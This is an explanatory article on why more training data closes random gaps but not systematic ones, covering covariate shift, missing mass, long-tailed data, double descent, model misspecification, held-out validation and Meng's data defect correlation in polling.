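# Benign and malignant gaps in training data: why more data closes random gaps and often not systematic ones

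## What makes a missing training case benign or malignant?

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples with known answers, and people then use the model on cases whose answers they do not know. Each example pairs an input x (a patient's age and test results, or the pixels of a photograph) with a label y (a diagnosis, or the word "cat"). The algorithm searches a family of functions for the one, f, with the smallest average loss on the examples. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how far the prediction f(x) is from the label y. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the average loss on the examples the empirical risk and contrasts it with the true risk, the expected loss over the whole population of cases. A model generalises well if it predicts accurately on cases that were not used to fit it.

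We usually trust the empirical risk because, if the examples and the later cases are independent draws from one distribution, the average loss of a given f on a large sample comes close to its true risk, just as a large random poll of voters comes close to the national figure. Data collection seldom works like that. Hospitals record only the people who come to them. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives the example of biologists, who have more sightings of a species from places that are easy to reach.

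The training distribution p'(x) describes how often each input occurs in the process that generates the training data, and the test distribution p(x) describes how often it occurs in the population where people use the model. Covariate shift occurs when these two distributions of the input features, or covariates, differ but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, using a model fitted to the US population of the 1980s to predict height from weight today may involve covariate shift, because the mix of body weights has changed but people of a given weight may be as tall as before. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization in the Presence of Distribution and Missingness* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift from prior probability shift, where the frequencies of the labels change, and from concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes.

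### The definition and what it applies to

The height example comes from Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, who also introduced the words "benign" and "malignant" for gaps in training data. Let S be the set of training cases and T the set of test cases, each built by repeated random draws followed by the removal of duplicates. The unknown instances are the test cases that do not occur in the training set:

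U = T − S

Chung and colleagues call an unknown instance benign if it is missing by chance, with p'(x) equal to p(x), and malignant if the two distributions differ. They write that additional training data can deal with benign instances, but that "this strategy fails for malignant instances". They make this claim in passing in their introduction, and they assume covariate shift.

U is almost never empty, even when every case is equally likely to be sampled. Suppose a town has 1,000 households and we draw one at random 1,000 times, putting each back before the next draw. The probability that a given household is never drawn is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.37, so we can expect about 370 households to be missing from the training set.

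Suppose that 100 of the households have no internet connection, and that the survey reaches each of these only a tenth as often as it reaches any other household. After 1,000 draws, about 90 of the 100 will be missing, compared with about 37 under fair sampling. Nobody can tell which of the 90 would have been missing through bad luck alone, because they look just like the households missing because of the survey's bias. Chung and colleagues apply "malignant" to instances, but the word really describes the process that left the cases out. That process can be detected only from which kinds of case are missing and how many of each, not from any single missing case.

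### What the missing cases do to the error

Chung and colleagues measure how badly a model generalises by the difference between its average loss on the test set and its average loss on the training set, the empirical generalisation error:

G_e = (1/n_T)·Σ_T L − (1/n_S)·Σ_S L

Here n_T and n_S are the numbers of cases in T and S, and Σ_T L and Σ_S L are the losses summed over each set. Write n_U for the number of unknown instances and Δ for their average loss. Then, they state,

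G_e = (n_U/n_T)·Δ + (1/n_T − 1/n_S)·Σ_S L

If every training case also belongs to T, then T splits into S and U with no overlap, so Σ_T L = Σ_S L + n_U·Δ. Substituting this into the definition of G_e and collecting the terms in Σ_S L gives the formula.

The formula in that derivation holds only when S is a subset of T, or when the model happens to have zero loss on every training case outside T. Otherwise it counts losses on training cases that the test set does not contain, and overstates G_e by the sum of those losses divided by n_T. In ordinary practice the subset condition fails completely, because testers deliberately keep training cases out of the test set. The condition makes better sense if T is the whole target population and S is a selection from it. Chung and colleagues say that their definition fits this selection model most naturally, and they leave the general case to future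 work.

When S does lie inside T, n_T equals n_S + n_U and the formula shortens to

G_e = (n_U/n_T)·(Δ − average loss on S)

The generalisation error, G_e, is the share of test cases that are missing from training, multiplied by how much higher the model's average loss is on them than on the cases it has seen. Suppose the test set T has 1,000 cases, the training set S contains 600 of them, and the average loss on S is 0.10. If the 400 missing cases resemble the others and have an average loss of 0.12, G_e is 0.008. If the 400 missing cases instead come mostly from a group the model handles badly, and have an average loss of 0.60, G_e is 0.2.

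The formula contains neither p(x) nor p'(x), so it cannot by itself distinguish a benign gap from a malignant one. The type of gap matters through its effect on Δ. If cases are missing by chance, there is no reason to expect them to be harder than the ones present, except that a model may have memorised details of its training cases. Systematic exclusion often does give a reason to expect the missing cases to be harder. G_e is also only a difference, so a model that predicts equally badly everywhere has a G_e of zero.

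### Rarely sampled and never sampled

Chung and colleagues' examples are groups of people. One set comes from a report on the US census by the Census Bureau's National Advisory Committee on Racial, Ethnic, and Other Populations (2016), *Administrative Records, Internet, and Hard to Count Population Working Group*. The committee listed people a census has trouble counting, including homeless people, undocumented immigrants, children, people who speak little English and people who distrust the government. It expected the trouble to continue as the Bureau turned to online forms and administrative records, because many of the same people have no internet at home and are hard to match to records.

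The other example is medical. For *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, Ferryman and Pitcan (2018) interviewed 21 researchers, bioethicists, technologists and patient advocates about bias in health data. Chung and colleagues quote a passage from that report about a "systematically describable group" of people who are outside the health care system, so nobody collects data on them.

Chung and colleagues stress that the problem in these examples is the complete absence of items as well as their under-representation. The census figures point mostly to under-representation. According to the National Advisory Committee, low-income people had an average return rate of 64% in the 2000 census, which is low but far from zero. O'Hare (2016), a consultant to the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity, put the net undercount of children under five in 2010 at 4.6%, or about a million children. The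 same census slightly overcounted adults, but it still found the great majority of young children, so they were represented as a group even though many individual children were missing.

The medical example is more mixed. MIT Technology Review reported in *The high tech medicine of the future may be biased* that health records hold relatively little information about uninsured people and those who do not see a doctor regularly. Someone who visits a clinic once in ten years has only a sparse record, and someone who never goes has none.

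A systematic gap can thus take two forms. An under-sampled region is a set of inputs that the training process draws too seldom, but does draw. An absent region is a set of inputs that occurs in the test distribution and that the training process never draws. Zadrozny supplies the notation to make this exact. Let s = 1 if a case from the population enters the training data and s = 0 if it does not. P(s=1|x) is then the chance of selection for an input x, and when selection depends on x alone,

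p'(x) = p(x)·P(s=1|x) / P(s=1)

P(s=1|x) is below average but greater than zero in an under-sampled region, and zero in an absent one. Zadrozny's correction for selection bias weights each training example by P(s=1)/P(s=1|x). This weight equals the density ratio p(x)/p'(x), which is how many times more common an input is in the test distribution than in the training distribution. In the town above, households without internet make up 10% of the population and about 1.1% of the draws, so their density ratio is roughly 9. If the survey exists only online, there are no examples from these households to weight, and computing their ratio would require dividing by zero.

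Drawing more samples from the unchanged training distribution affects the two forms differently. When offline households are under-sampled, increasing the draws from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the number missing from the town's training set from about 90 to about 33, and with 50,000 draws it is probably zero. An online-only survey still misses all 100. Even in the under-sampled case, more draws can empty U without correcting p'(x). Unless someone removes the duplicates, offline households still supply only 1.1% of the rows.

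It can be hard to tell from a single sample whether a missing case is benign or malignant. If a type of household accounts for one draw in 10,000, about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 draws will contain no such household. Those samples look the same as they would if the survey could never reach households of that type.

### The other "unknown unknowns"

Chung and colleagues call the members of U "unknown unknowns" because the modeller doesn't know how many there are or what their features look like. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) had already used the phrase differently in *Beat the Machine*, for cases in which a model is confident and wrong. They paid crowd workers to find web pages that would fool classifiers for hate speech and adult content, and paid more the more confident the classifier was in its mistake. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had classified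 an objectionable page as harmless with 100% confidence. Ordinary checks tend to miss such errors because they concentrate on cases where the model is unsure.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, kept that meaning and tied it to biased training data. In their example, the training photographs show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. White dogs are unknown unknowns in both senses here, because the training data contain none and the model is confidently wrong about them.

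One sense concerns the contents of the data and the other the errors of a model, so a case can easily fit one without fitting the other. A new photograph of a black dog belongs to U if it was not in the training set, but the model will very likely get it right. A model from too simple a family can also be confidently wrong about a case in its own training set.

The dog example also shows that whether a region is missing depends on how the inputs are divided. The training set contains dogs and white animals, but no white dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data cluster in such describable regions rather than scattering at random. Attenberg and colleagues had some evidence for this, since the pages their workers found formed coherent patterns that a new model could partly learn.

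### Missing records and missing values

Statisticians have a much older vocabulary for missing data, which seems to match the distinction between benign and malignant gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to be missing. Textbooks now distinguish three classes. Suppose a survey asks about salary. If spilled coffee has blotted out some answers, they are missing completely at random, which means that the chance of a blank does not depend on any of the data. If people in certain districts tend to skip the question, but blanks within each district are unrelated to salary, the answers are missing at random, which means that the chance of a blank depends only on values the analyst can see. If high earners skip the question more often than others in the same district, the answers are missing not at random.

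Researchers have not used these terms consistently. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's paper, and that later writers used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one about the pattern of missing values that occurred and a stronger one about every pattern that could have occurred. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) explains that no one can establish from the data that values are missing at random.

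Zadrozny applied these classes to the selection of training examples. Selection that depends on neither x nor y corresponds to missing completely at random, which is the benign case. Selection that depends on x alone corresponds to missing at random, and the malignant gaps of Chung and colleagues would fall in this class.

But Zadrozny also observed that statisticians mostly deal with missing features, whereas here whole examples are missing, and the comparison fails because of this difference. Under the stronger definition of missing at random that Seaman and colleagues give, two records that agree in their observed part must have the same chance of showing the same blanks. A record that is missing altogether has no observed part, so any two records agree trivially and must have the same chance of going missing. That condition is the same as missing completely at random, so missing at random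 is no longer a separate middle class. The two classes differ only if the analyst also knows x for the unselected cases, as a hospital might if it has admission data for every patient but outcomes for only some.

Chung, Mortensen and colleagues met this problem in practice in an earlier database paper, *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015). They wanted to estimate the total number of employees at all US technology companies from lists that crowd workers had compiled, in which large, famous firms appear more often than start-ups. They classed the problem as missing not at random and found that nearly all the existing methods for that class need part of the record. For example, a statistician can estimate a withheld salary from the person's home address. A company that appears on no list has no partial record to work from, and the analyst doesn't even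 know how many such companies there are.

### When the label decides who is missing

All of this took p(y|x) to be the same in training and in use. That fails if the chance of selection depends on the label even among cases with identical inputs. In Zadrozny's notation,

p'(y|x) = p(y|x)·P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1|x)

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain profile suffer a side effect, and these patients are half as likely as the rest to stay in the study. Among the patients who remain, the rate is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A larger study run the same way will estimate this 11% more precisely, not the true rate of 20%.

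Such a gap is systematic, but it is not covariate shift, so Chung and colleagues' analysis does not cover it. Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-at-Random Sample Selection Bias* that most proposed corrections for selection bias assume selection is independent of the label given the observed variables, and cannot properly handle cases where it is not. Zadrozny thought there was no hope of learning the relation between x and y from such a sample without further variables that account for the selection and are also recorded for the unselected cases.

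If whether a case is missing depends on its label only because x lacks a relevant variable, adding that variable can remove the dependence. Zadrozny's example is a treatment that doctors do not assign at random. A model that predicts the treatment's side effects should include as inputs whatever the doctors considered when choosing whom to treat, even factors with no direct bearing on the side effects.

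## What does each kind of gap do to a fitted model as the training set grows?

Random gaps close as the training set grows, because each new draw from the test distribution gives every kind of case another chance to appear. The missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of case absent from a sample, measures how much of the gap remains. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) describes it as the probability that the next draw will belong to a new kind. A kind might be a species of fish, a word or a type of household.

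If kind i has probability p_i, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. Whenever they do, it adds p_i to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^n

Suppose there are 100 kinds of case, all equally common. The expected missing mass, meaning the average probability of the kinds not yet seen, is then 0.99^n, or about 37% after 100 draws, 4.9% after 300 and 0.7% after 500. In a large sample, the actual missing mass is seldom far from this average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates a bound showing that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 draws and an excess of three percentage points, the bound is about one in 8,000.

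Now let the training process draw kind i with a different probability, p'_i. Whether the sample contains the kind depends on p'_i, while its share of the test cases is still p_i. The expected unseen share of the test distribution becomes

Σ p_i·(1 − p'_i)^n

As the training set grows, any term with p'_i above zero, however small, shrinks toward zero, while a term with p'_i = 0 stays at p_i. The table shows this for the 100 kinds under fair sampling, under a process that draws ten of the kinds a tenth as often as each of the others, and under a process that never draws those ten.

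| Draws | Fair sampling | Ten kinds under-sampled | Ten kinds absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| 5,000 | below 0.01% | 0.04% | 10.0% |

After 100 draws, the three processes leave nearly the same share unseen, because chance still accounts for most of it. By 5,000 draws, only the absent kinds matter, and further sampling cannot bring the unseen share below 10%.

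### Long tails

Equally common kinds are the easy case. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove that under fair sampling the expected missing mass goes to zero for every distribution, but at very different speeds. With 100 kinds and 500 draws, it is highest when one kind has about 80% of the probability and the other 99 have about 0.2% each. The expected missing mass is then 7.3%, eleven times the figure for equally common kinds. If the number of kinds is infinite, the decline can be arbitrarily slow. For any sequence that falls to zero, some distribution has an expected missing mass that stays above it at every sample size.

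*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same sum as the expected error of a simple learner that stores every labelled case and errs exactly when it meets a kind it has not stored. Many real frequencies, such as those of words, roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has frequency proportional to i^−(α+1). The learner's error then falls in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)). Halving the error takes four times as much data when α = 1 and about 2,000 times as much when α = 0.1.

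The decline is slow because, at any training set size n, most of the error comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Much more common kinds have already appeared in the training set, and much rarer ones hardly ever appear among the test cases. A long tail always has more kinds at the next lower frequency. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that researchers found exactly this exponent independently in studies of people doing debugging, assembly and repair work and in work on language models.

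Hutter's sum uses one number for both how often a kind occurs and how much error it causes, while Zhao and Ren (2026) use separate ones in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. If the r-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to r^−ζ, and adds error proportional to r^−β until the model has seen it, the total error falls in proportion to n^(−(β−1)/ζ). We can apply their formula to a systematic gap by letting ζ describe the training distribution and β the test distribution. If β = 2, fair sampling makes ζ = 2 as well, and halving the error takes four times the data. If the training process makes rare kinds rarer, with ζ = 4, halving the error takes 16 times the data. The error still goes to zero, because every kind does occur in training.

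Chung and colleagues wrote that benign instances "do not have much harmful impact on model quality". Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives good reason to doubt this for long-tailed data, even when training and test data come from the same distribution. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles, and supposes that a learner often cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen at least one example from it. Many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a long-tailed sample. Some of these are so rare that they will practically never come up again, but others have a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and will come up among the test cases. The learner cannot tell which kind it has from a single example, so if it ignores such examples as outliers,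 it will also lose the ones that matter.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring them:

expected error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of training cases that occur once and that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that occurred exactly once in the sample. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training cases and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten classes and the learner guesses at these cases, it gets nine in ten of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because the missing mass is also about 17% and a guess is right one time in ten.

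Ten times as many training cases would reduce the missing mass in this example to about 2.4%. With 50,000 equally common subpopulations, the same increase would reduce it to 0.005%.

Feldman says that a learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the whole set, but probably would not if that example were left out. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, provides some evidence that real models depend on such memorising. Feldman cites results in which private training reached 98% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 82.7% on the house numbers of SVHN, while the same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. These losses in accuracy fit the theory, but they may not come entirely from rare cases, because private training can also disturb what a model learns about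 common ones. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets.

The missing mass can also overstate the harm, since most models do more than recall stored cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorised rare examples may be able to combine their features to predict correctly on combinations it has never seen.

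### Variance, and how more data can hurt for a while

When a model has few parameters, every training case helps fit all of them, so a missing case does not leave a hole in one place. Random sampling instead causes variance, meaning that two fair samples of the same size produce somewhat different fits.

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The best straight line for these test inputs is y = x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. A line fitted to a fair sample of n points lies near this best line, and for large n the difference adds about 1/(70n) to the expected test error. That is 0.00014 with 100 points and 0.000014 with 1,000.

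Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the general rule that the distance between the fitted parameters and their limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, even when the model is wrong. The extra squared error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A random gap in the data does not change the limit.

The decline is not always steady, however. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, describes a setting with no shift in which additional fair samples make the model worse before they make it better. The inputs have d = 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise, with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The true weights β have length 1. When there are fewer cases than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly,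 and gradient descent started at zero finds the shortest of them. For large d, the expected test error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

(1 − n/d)·‖β‖² + σ²·n/(d − n) for n < d

σ²·d/(n − d) for n > d

The (1 − n/d)·‖β‖² term falls steadily as the data cover more directions in the space of inputs. The noise term grows, and becomes very large as n approaches d. With these numbers the error is 0.51 at 500 cases and 0.19 at 900. At 990 cases it rises to 1.0, no better than predicting zero for every input. It falls again after n passes 1,000, to 0.1 at 1,100 cases and 0.01 at 2,000.

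The peak arises because exactly one weight vector fits all the data when n equals d, and it has to be very long to fit the noise too. When there are far fewer cases, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and some of them are short. No perfect fit exists with far more cases, and least squares averages the noise out. This pattern is called sample-wise double descent, and *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) supports it with central limit theorems, which can be used to build and compare confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes.

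Neural networks show similar peaks, and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) says that the cause is still not fully understood. Cheng and Spiegel varied the width of image classifiers rather than the number of training cases, and randomised some or all of the training labels. With entirely random labels, the best any model can do is give all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of 2.303. Near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659. Averaging the predictions of many networks, sampled to approximate Bayesian inference, kept the loss at 2.303 on the same data. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fit to noisy data, which would be a fault more of the procedure than of the sample. The title of *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) indicates that regularisation, which penalises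 large weights, can also reduce the peak.

A rise in test error after adding data does not prove that there is a systematic gap. In Nakkiran's setting, error would rise even on held-out cases from the same source, and enough further data would bring it back down.

### Why a systematic gap leaves a lasting error

In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², suppose the training inputs come only from the upper half of the interval, between 0.5 and 1, while the test inputs still cover all of it. As n grows, the fitted line approaches 1.5x − 0.542. Its mean squared error is 0.00035 on the training distribution and 0.042 on the test distribution, about 120 times as much. If 10% of the training inputs come from the lower half of the interval, rather than the 50% that fair sampling would give, the line approaches 1.19x − 0.301 and the test error approaches 0.0101.

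| Training inputs | Limiting line | Error on the training distribution | Error on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 0 to 1 | x − 0.167 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| One tenth from the lower half | 1.19x − 0.301 | 0.0040 | 0.0101 |
| Upper half only | 1.5x − 0.542 | 0.00035 | 0.042 |

More of the same data brings the fitted line closer to these limits but does not change them. A line fitted to 20 fairly drawn points has an expected test error of roughly 0.006, far below that of a line fitted to a million points from the upper half.

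Least squares minimises the average squared error on the training set. For any given line, this average approaches the expected squared error under p'(x) as n grows, so the fitted line approaches the line with the smallest expected squared error under p'(x). The calculation does not use the test distribution p(x).

The same holds for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which reduces to least squares if the noise is normal with constant variance. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if no member of the model family is true. The Stanford notes sketch the argument. Suppose the data come from a distribution g, and the model offers distributions f_θ. The average log-likelihood of θ converges to

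E_g[log g] − D(g ‖ f_θ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far f_θ is from g that equals zero only if the two are the same. The first term does not depend on θ. Maximising the likelihood therefore comes down, in the limit, to finding the member of the family closest to the distribution that generated the data.

In supervised learning under covariate shift, that distribution is p'(x) combined with p(y|x), and the divergence becomes an average over inputs:

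∫ p'(x)·D( p(·|x) ‖ f_θ(·|x) ) dx

For the test distribution, the same average would use p(x) in place of p'(x). If some θ makes the divergence zero at every input, the weights make no difference, so well-specified models avoid the lasting error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes that case in detail. If no θ makes the divergence zero everywhere, a better fit in one region reduces accuracy in another, and the weights p'(x) determine which region is fitted better. The line in the example is less accurate in the lower half, where there are few or no training cases.

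Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, made the same distinction. When the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best weights for the training cases are the density ratios p(x)/p'(x), but when the model is correctly specified, the ordinary unweighted estimate is best.

Several statisticians treat this dependence on the inputs as the mark of a wrong model. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the slope and intercept of the best straight line through a curved relation depend on the distribution of the inputs, whereas those of the best line through a straight relation do not. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes defining misspecification as this dependence.

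A systematic gap can easily mislead people who compare studies. One team might sample the whole interval and find a slope of 1, while another samples only the upper half and finds a slope of 1.5. With large samples both estimates will be precise, so the teams may well conclude that the relation between x and y differs between their populations, when only the inputs differ. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes this point about meta-analyses, where estimates may vary because the inputs differ and the model is wrong. Such differences in the inputs are easy to see with one input variable, but with many they can become almost impossible to diagnose from the summary statistics that studies report.

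A larger training set can also make a wrong estimate more precise. According to White's abstract, the standard statistical tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and the estimate may converge to something other than the quantity the analyst wanted. Suppose an analyst wants the average slope of the curve over the whole interval, which is 1, but has data only from the upper half. As the training set grows, the estimates will cluster more tightly around 1.5.

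### Held-out data from the same source

Practitioners usually check a model by fitting it to part of their data and measuring its error on the held-out remainder. If the data come only from the upper half, so do the held-out cases. The line 1.5x − 0.542 then has a held-out error of 0.00035, the same as its training error, so the check doesn't reveal the gap.

The held-out check makes the biased sample look better. On fair data, the best line for the full interval has a held-out error of 0.0056, 16 times the figure for the upper half. Anyone comparing the two projects by their own held-out errors would pick the model whose error in use is about 7.5 times as high. *Models as Approximations I* explains that a wrong model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range of inputs, because a simple approximation works better there. Excluding difficult or unusual cases raises the measured accuracy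 because the remaining task is easier.

When the lower half supplies a tenth of the data, the overall held-out error is 0.0040, which still looks better than the fair model's 0.0056. But an analyst who splits the held-out set at 0.5 will see that the error is about 0.018 on cases from the lower half and 0.0024 on the others. To work out the error in use, the analyst also needs to know how common the lower half is in the target population.

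Cross-validation repeats the procedure over several splits of the data and averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the estimate, but every split comes from the same source, so the average still estimates performance on that source. Ge and colleagues note the same problem in training, where the loss on the source data is not a faithful estimate of performance on the target population.

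### Where there are no data at all

The straight line did badly in the lower half partly because a line cannot bend. A model flexible enough to follow the curve solves this problem if the training process draws at least some cases from every region and the sample is large enough to show the curve's shape. If the process never draws cases from a region, flexibility alone does not help there, because the data do not constrain the function in that region.

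Consider the family of functions

x² + c·max(0, 0.5 − x)

For every value of c, the function equals x² between 0.5 and 1, so its training error on data from the upper half is zero, and more data from that half cannot distinguish one c from another. The functions differ in the lower half, and the test error is c²/24, which is zero for c = 0, about 0.042 for c = 1 and more than 4 for c = 10. If a model family contains all these functions, a model from it can fit the training data perfectly and still have any test error, however large.

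A learning algorithm still returns one function. It is the algorithm's built-in preferences, which researchers call its inductive bias, that decide which. Suppose three learners each receive an unlimited supply of data from the upper half:

- A nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the closest training case. It predicts 0.25 everywhere below 0.5, and its test error is about 0.017.
- A smooth curve that continues in a straight line beyond the edge of the data predicts x − 0.25 there, with a test error of about 0.006.
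- A quadratic polynomial recovers x² exactly and has a test error of zero.

All three have zero error on the training distribution. The quadratic does best here because the true curve happens to be quadratic. If the true curve were instead flat at 0.25 for inputs below 0.5, the training data would be identical, but the nearest-neighbour rule would be perfect.

Nakkiran's linear model shows how such a preference arises. With fewer cases than features, many weight vectors fit the data equally well. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions spanned by the training inputs. If it starts from zero, it leaves the weights at zero in every other direction, and so arrives at the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Under fair sampling, the training inputs span every direction once there are as many cases as features.

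Gaps caused by systematic exclusion can remain however large the training set grows. Suppose a bank's model has a feature that is 1 for applicants without a fixed address and 0 for everyone else, and the training data includes no applicants without a fixed address. The feature is then 0 in every row, so changing its weight has no effect on the training loss. Gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value, whether there are a thousand rows or a billion. If that value is zero, the model treats applicants without a fixed address the same as otherwise identical applicants who have one. This may be roughly right or badly wrong, and the training data provides no evidence either way.

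The same problem is harder to notice in the previous section's photographs of black dogs and pale cats. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would both label every photograph correctly, so a million more such photographs would not determine which rule a network learns. That depends on which one its architecture and training procedure make easier to learn.

All three learners fit the biased data perfectly, and one of them also predicts perfectly everywhere else. That learner is a counterexample to Chung and colleagues' claim that the better a model fits biased training data, the harder it becomes for the model to handle new test data.

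### How this differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data, such as label noise, that do not recur in other data from the same source. Its training error is much lower than its error on held-out data from that source. A simpler model, stronger regularisation or more data from that source will usually help, although adding data can temporarily increase the held-out error, as Nakkiran describes.

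The line fitted to the upper half has none of these symptoms. With a large sample, its training and held-out errors are both 0.00035. The entire problem is the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution error. Someone using cross-validation to choose between the nearest-neighbour rule and the quadratic will find errors close to zero for both, although their test errors are 0.017 and zero respectively.

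For this reason Chung and colleagues call the problem of malignant instances "orthogonal" to overfitting and underfitting. They are right about overfitting, since a systematic gap can cause error even with no noise and an unlimited sample. But "orthogonal" is too strong for underfitting. With a tenth of the training cases in the lower half, the line's test error stays above that of the best line only because a straight line is too simple for the curve. A quadratic fitted to the same cases would have no error. If the training set has no cases in the lower half, a richer family of models may contain the true function, but it will also contain more functions that fit the training data equally well and are wrong below 0.5.

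## What happens in practice when more data come from the same skewed source?

If a team collects more data from a skewed source, its model's error on the target population may keep falling, level off or rise. Studies of real data have found all three. An average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, is the easiest case to analyse because its error follows an exact formula. It is a model without inputs, so it makes the same prediction for everyone and cannot adjust for who is missing.

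### The error of an average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the formula for a population of N people. Let G be the quantity we want to average, for example 1 for each person who supports the candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for the others, and let f = n/N be the share of the population in the dataset. The sample mean is the population average of R·G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves

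sample mean − population mean = Cov(R, G) / f

where Cov(R, G) is the covariance of R and G across the population. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), so if σ is the standard deviation of G,

sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((1−f)/f) · σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values of G are more likely to be in the dataset, and zero if being in the dataset is unrelated to G. The middle factor measures how much of the population is missing, and it reaches zero when the dataset contains everyone. The last factor, σ, measures how much G varies from person to person. If everyone had the same G, any sample would give the right answer. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

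Meng uses the formula to work out how large a simple random sample would have the same mean squared error as a given skewed dataset. A random sample of m people, where m is small compared with the population, has a mean squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to ρ²·σ²·(1−f)/f gives the effective sample size:

m ≈ f / ((1−f)·ρ²)

Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters. If all the late polls together had 2.3 million responses, equal to 1% of eligible voters, and the same ρ, their effective sample size would be 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

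A correlation of 0.005 is far larger than the typical size of ρ under simple random sampling, which is about 1/√N, or 0.00007 for 230 million voters. If half of the voters support Trump, a ρ of −0.005 means that about 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of other voters. The polls then put his support at 47.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low.

Suppose the pollsters double their effort, so that 1.9% of his supporters and 2.1% of the others respond. They now have 4.6 million responses, and the estimate is still 47.5%. Doubling f would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ has changed from −0.0050 to −0.0071, and the two changes cancel. More of the same data leaves the bias unchanged, and therefore the effective sample size too.

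The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error at several sample sizes, in percentage points.

| Responses | Fair sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.3 million | 0.03 | 2.5 |

In a small sample, chance causes most of the error, so more responses help even though the source is skewed. At the effective sample size, the random error has shrunk to the size of the bias, and beyond that point the total error levels off.

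The usual margin of error, however, keeps shrinking as responses are added. With 2.3 million responses it is about 0.07 points, so an analyst who treats the polls as a random sample will report a narrow interval far from the true value. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population, because few people are missing. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of the people it contacts with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The administrative data give the more accurate average unless their ρ is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If they cover only 50% of the population, the limit is about 13 times.

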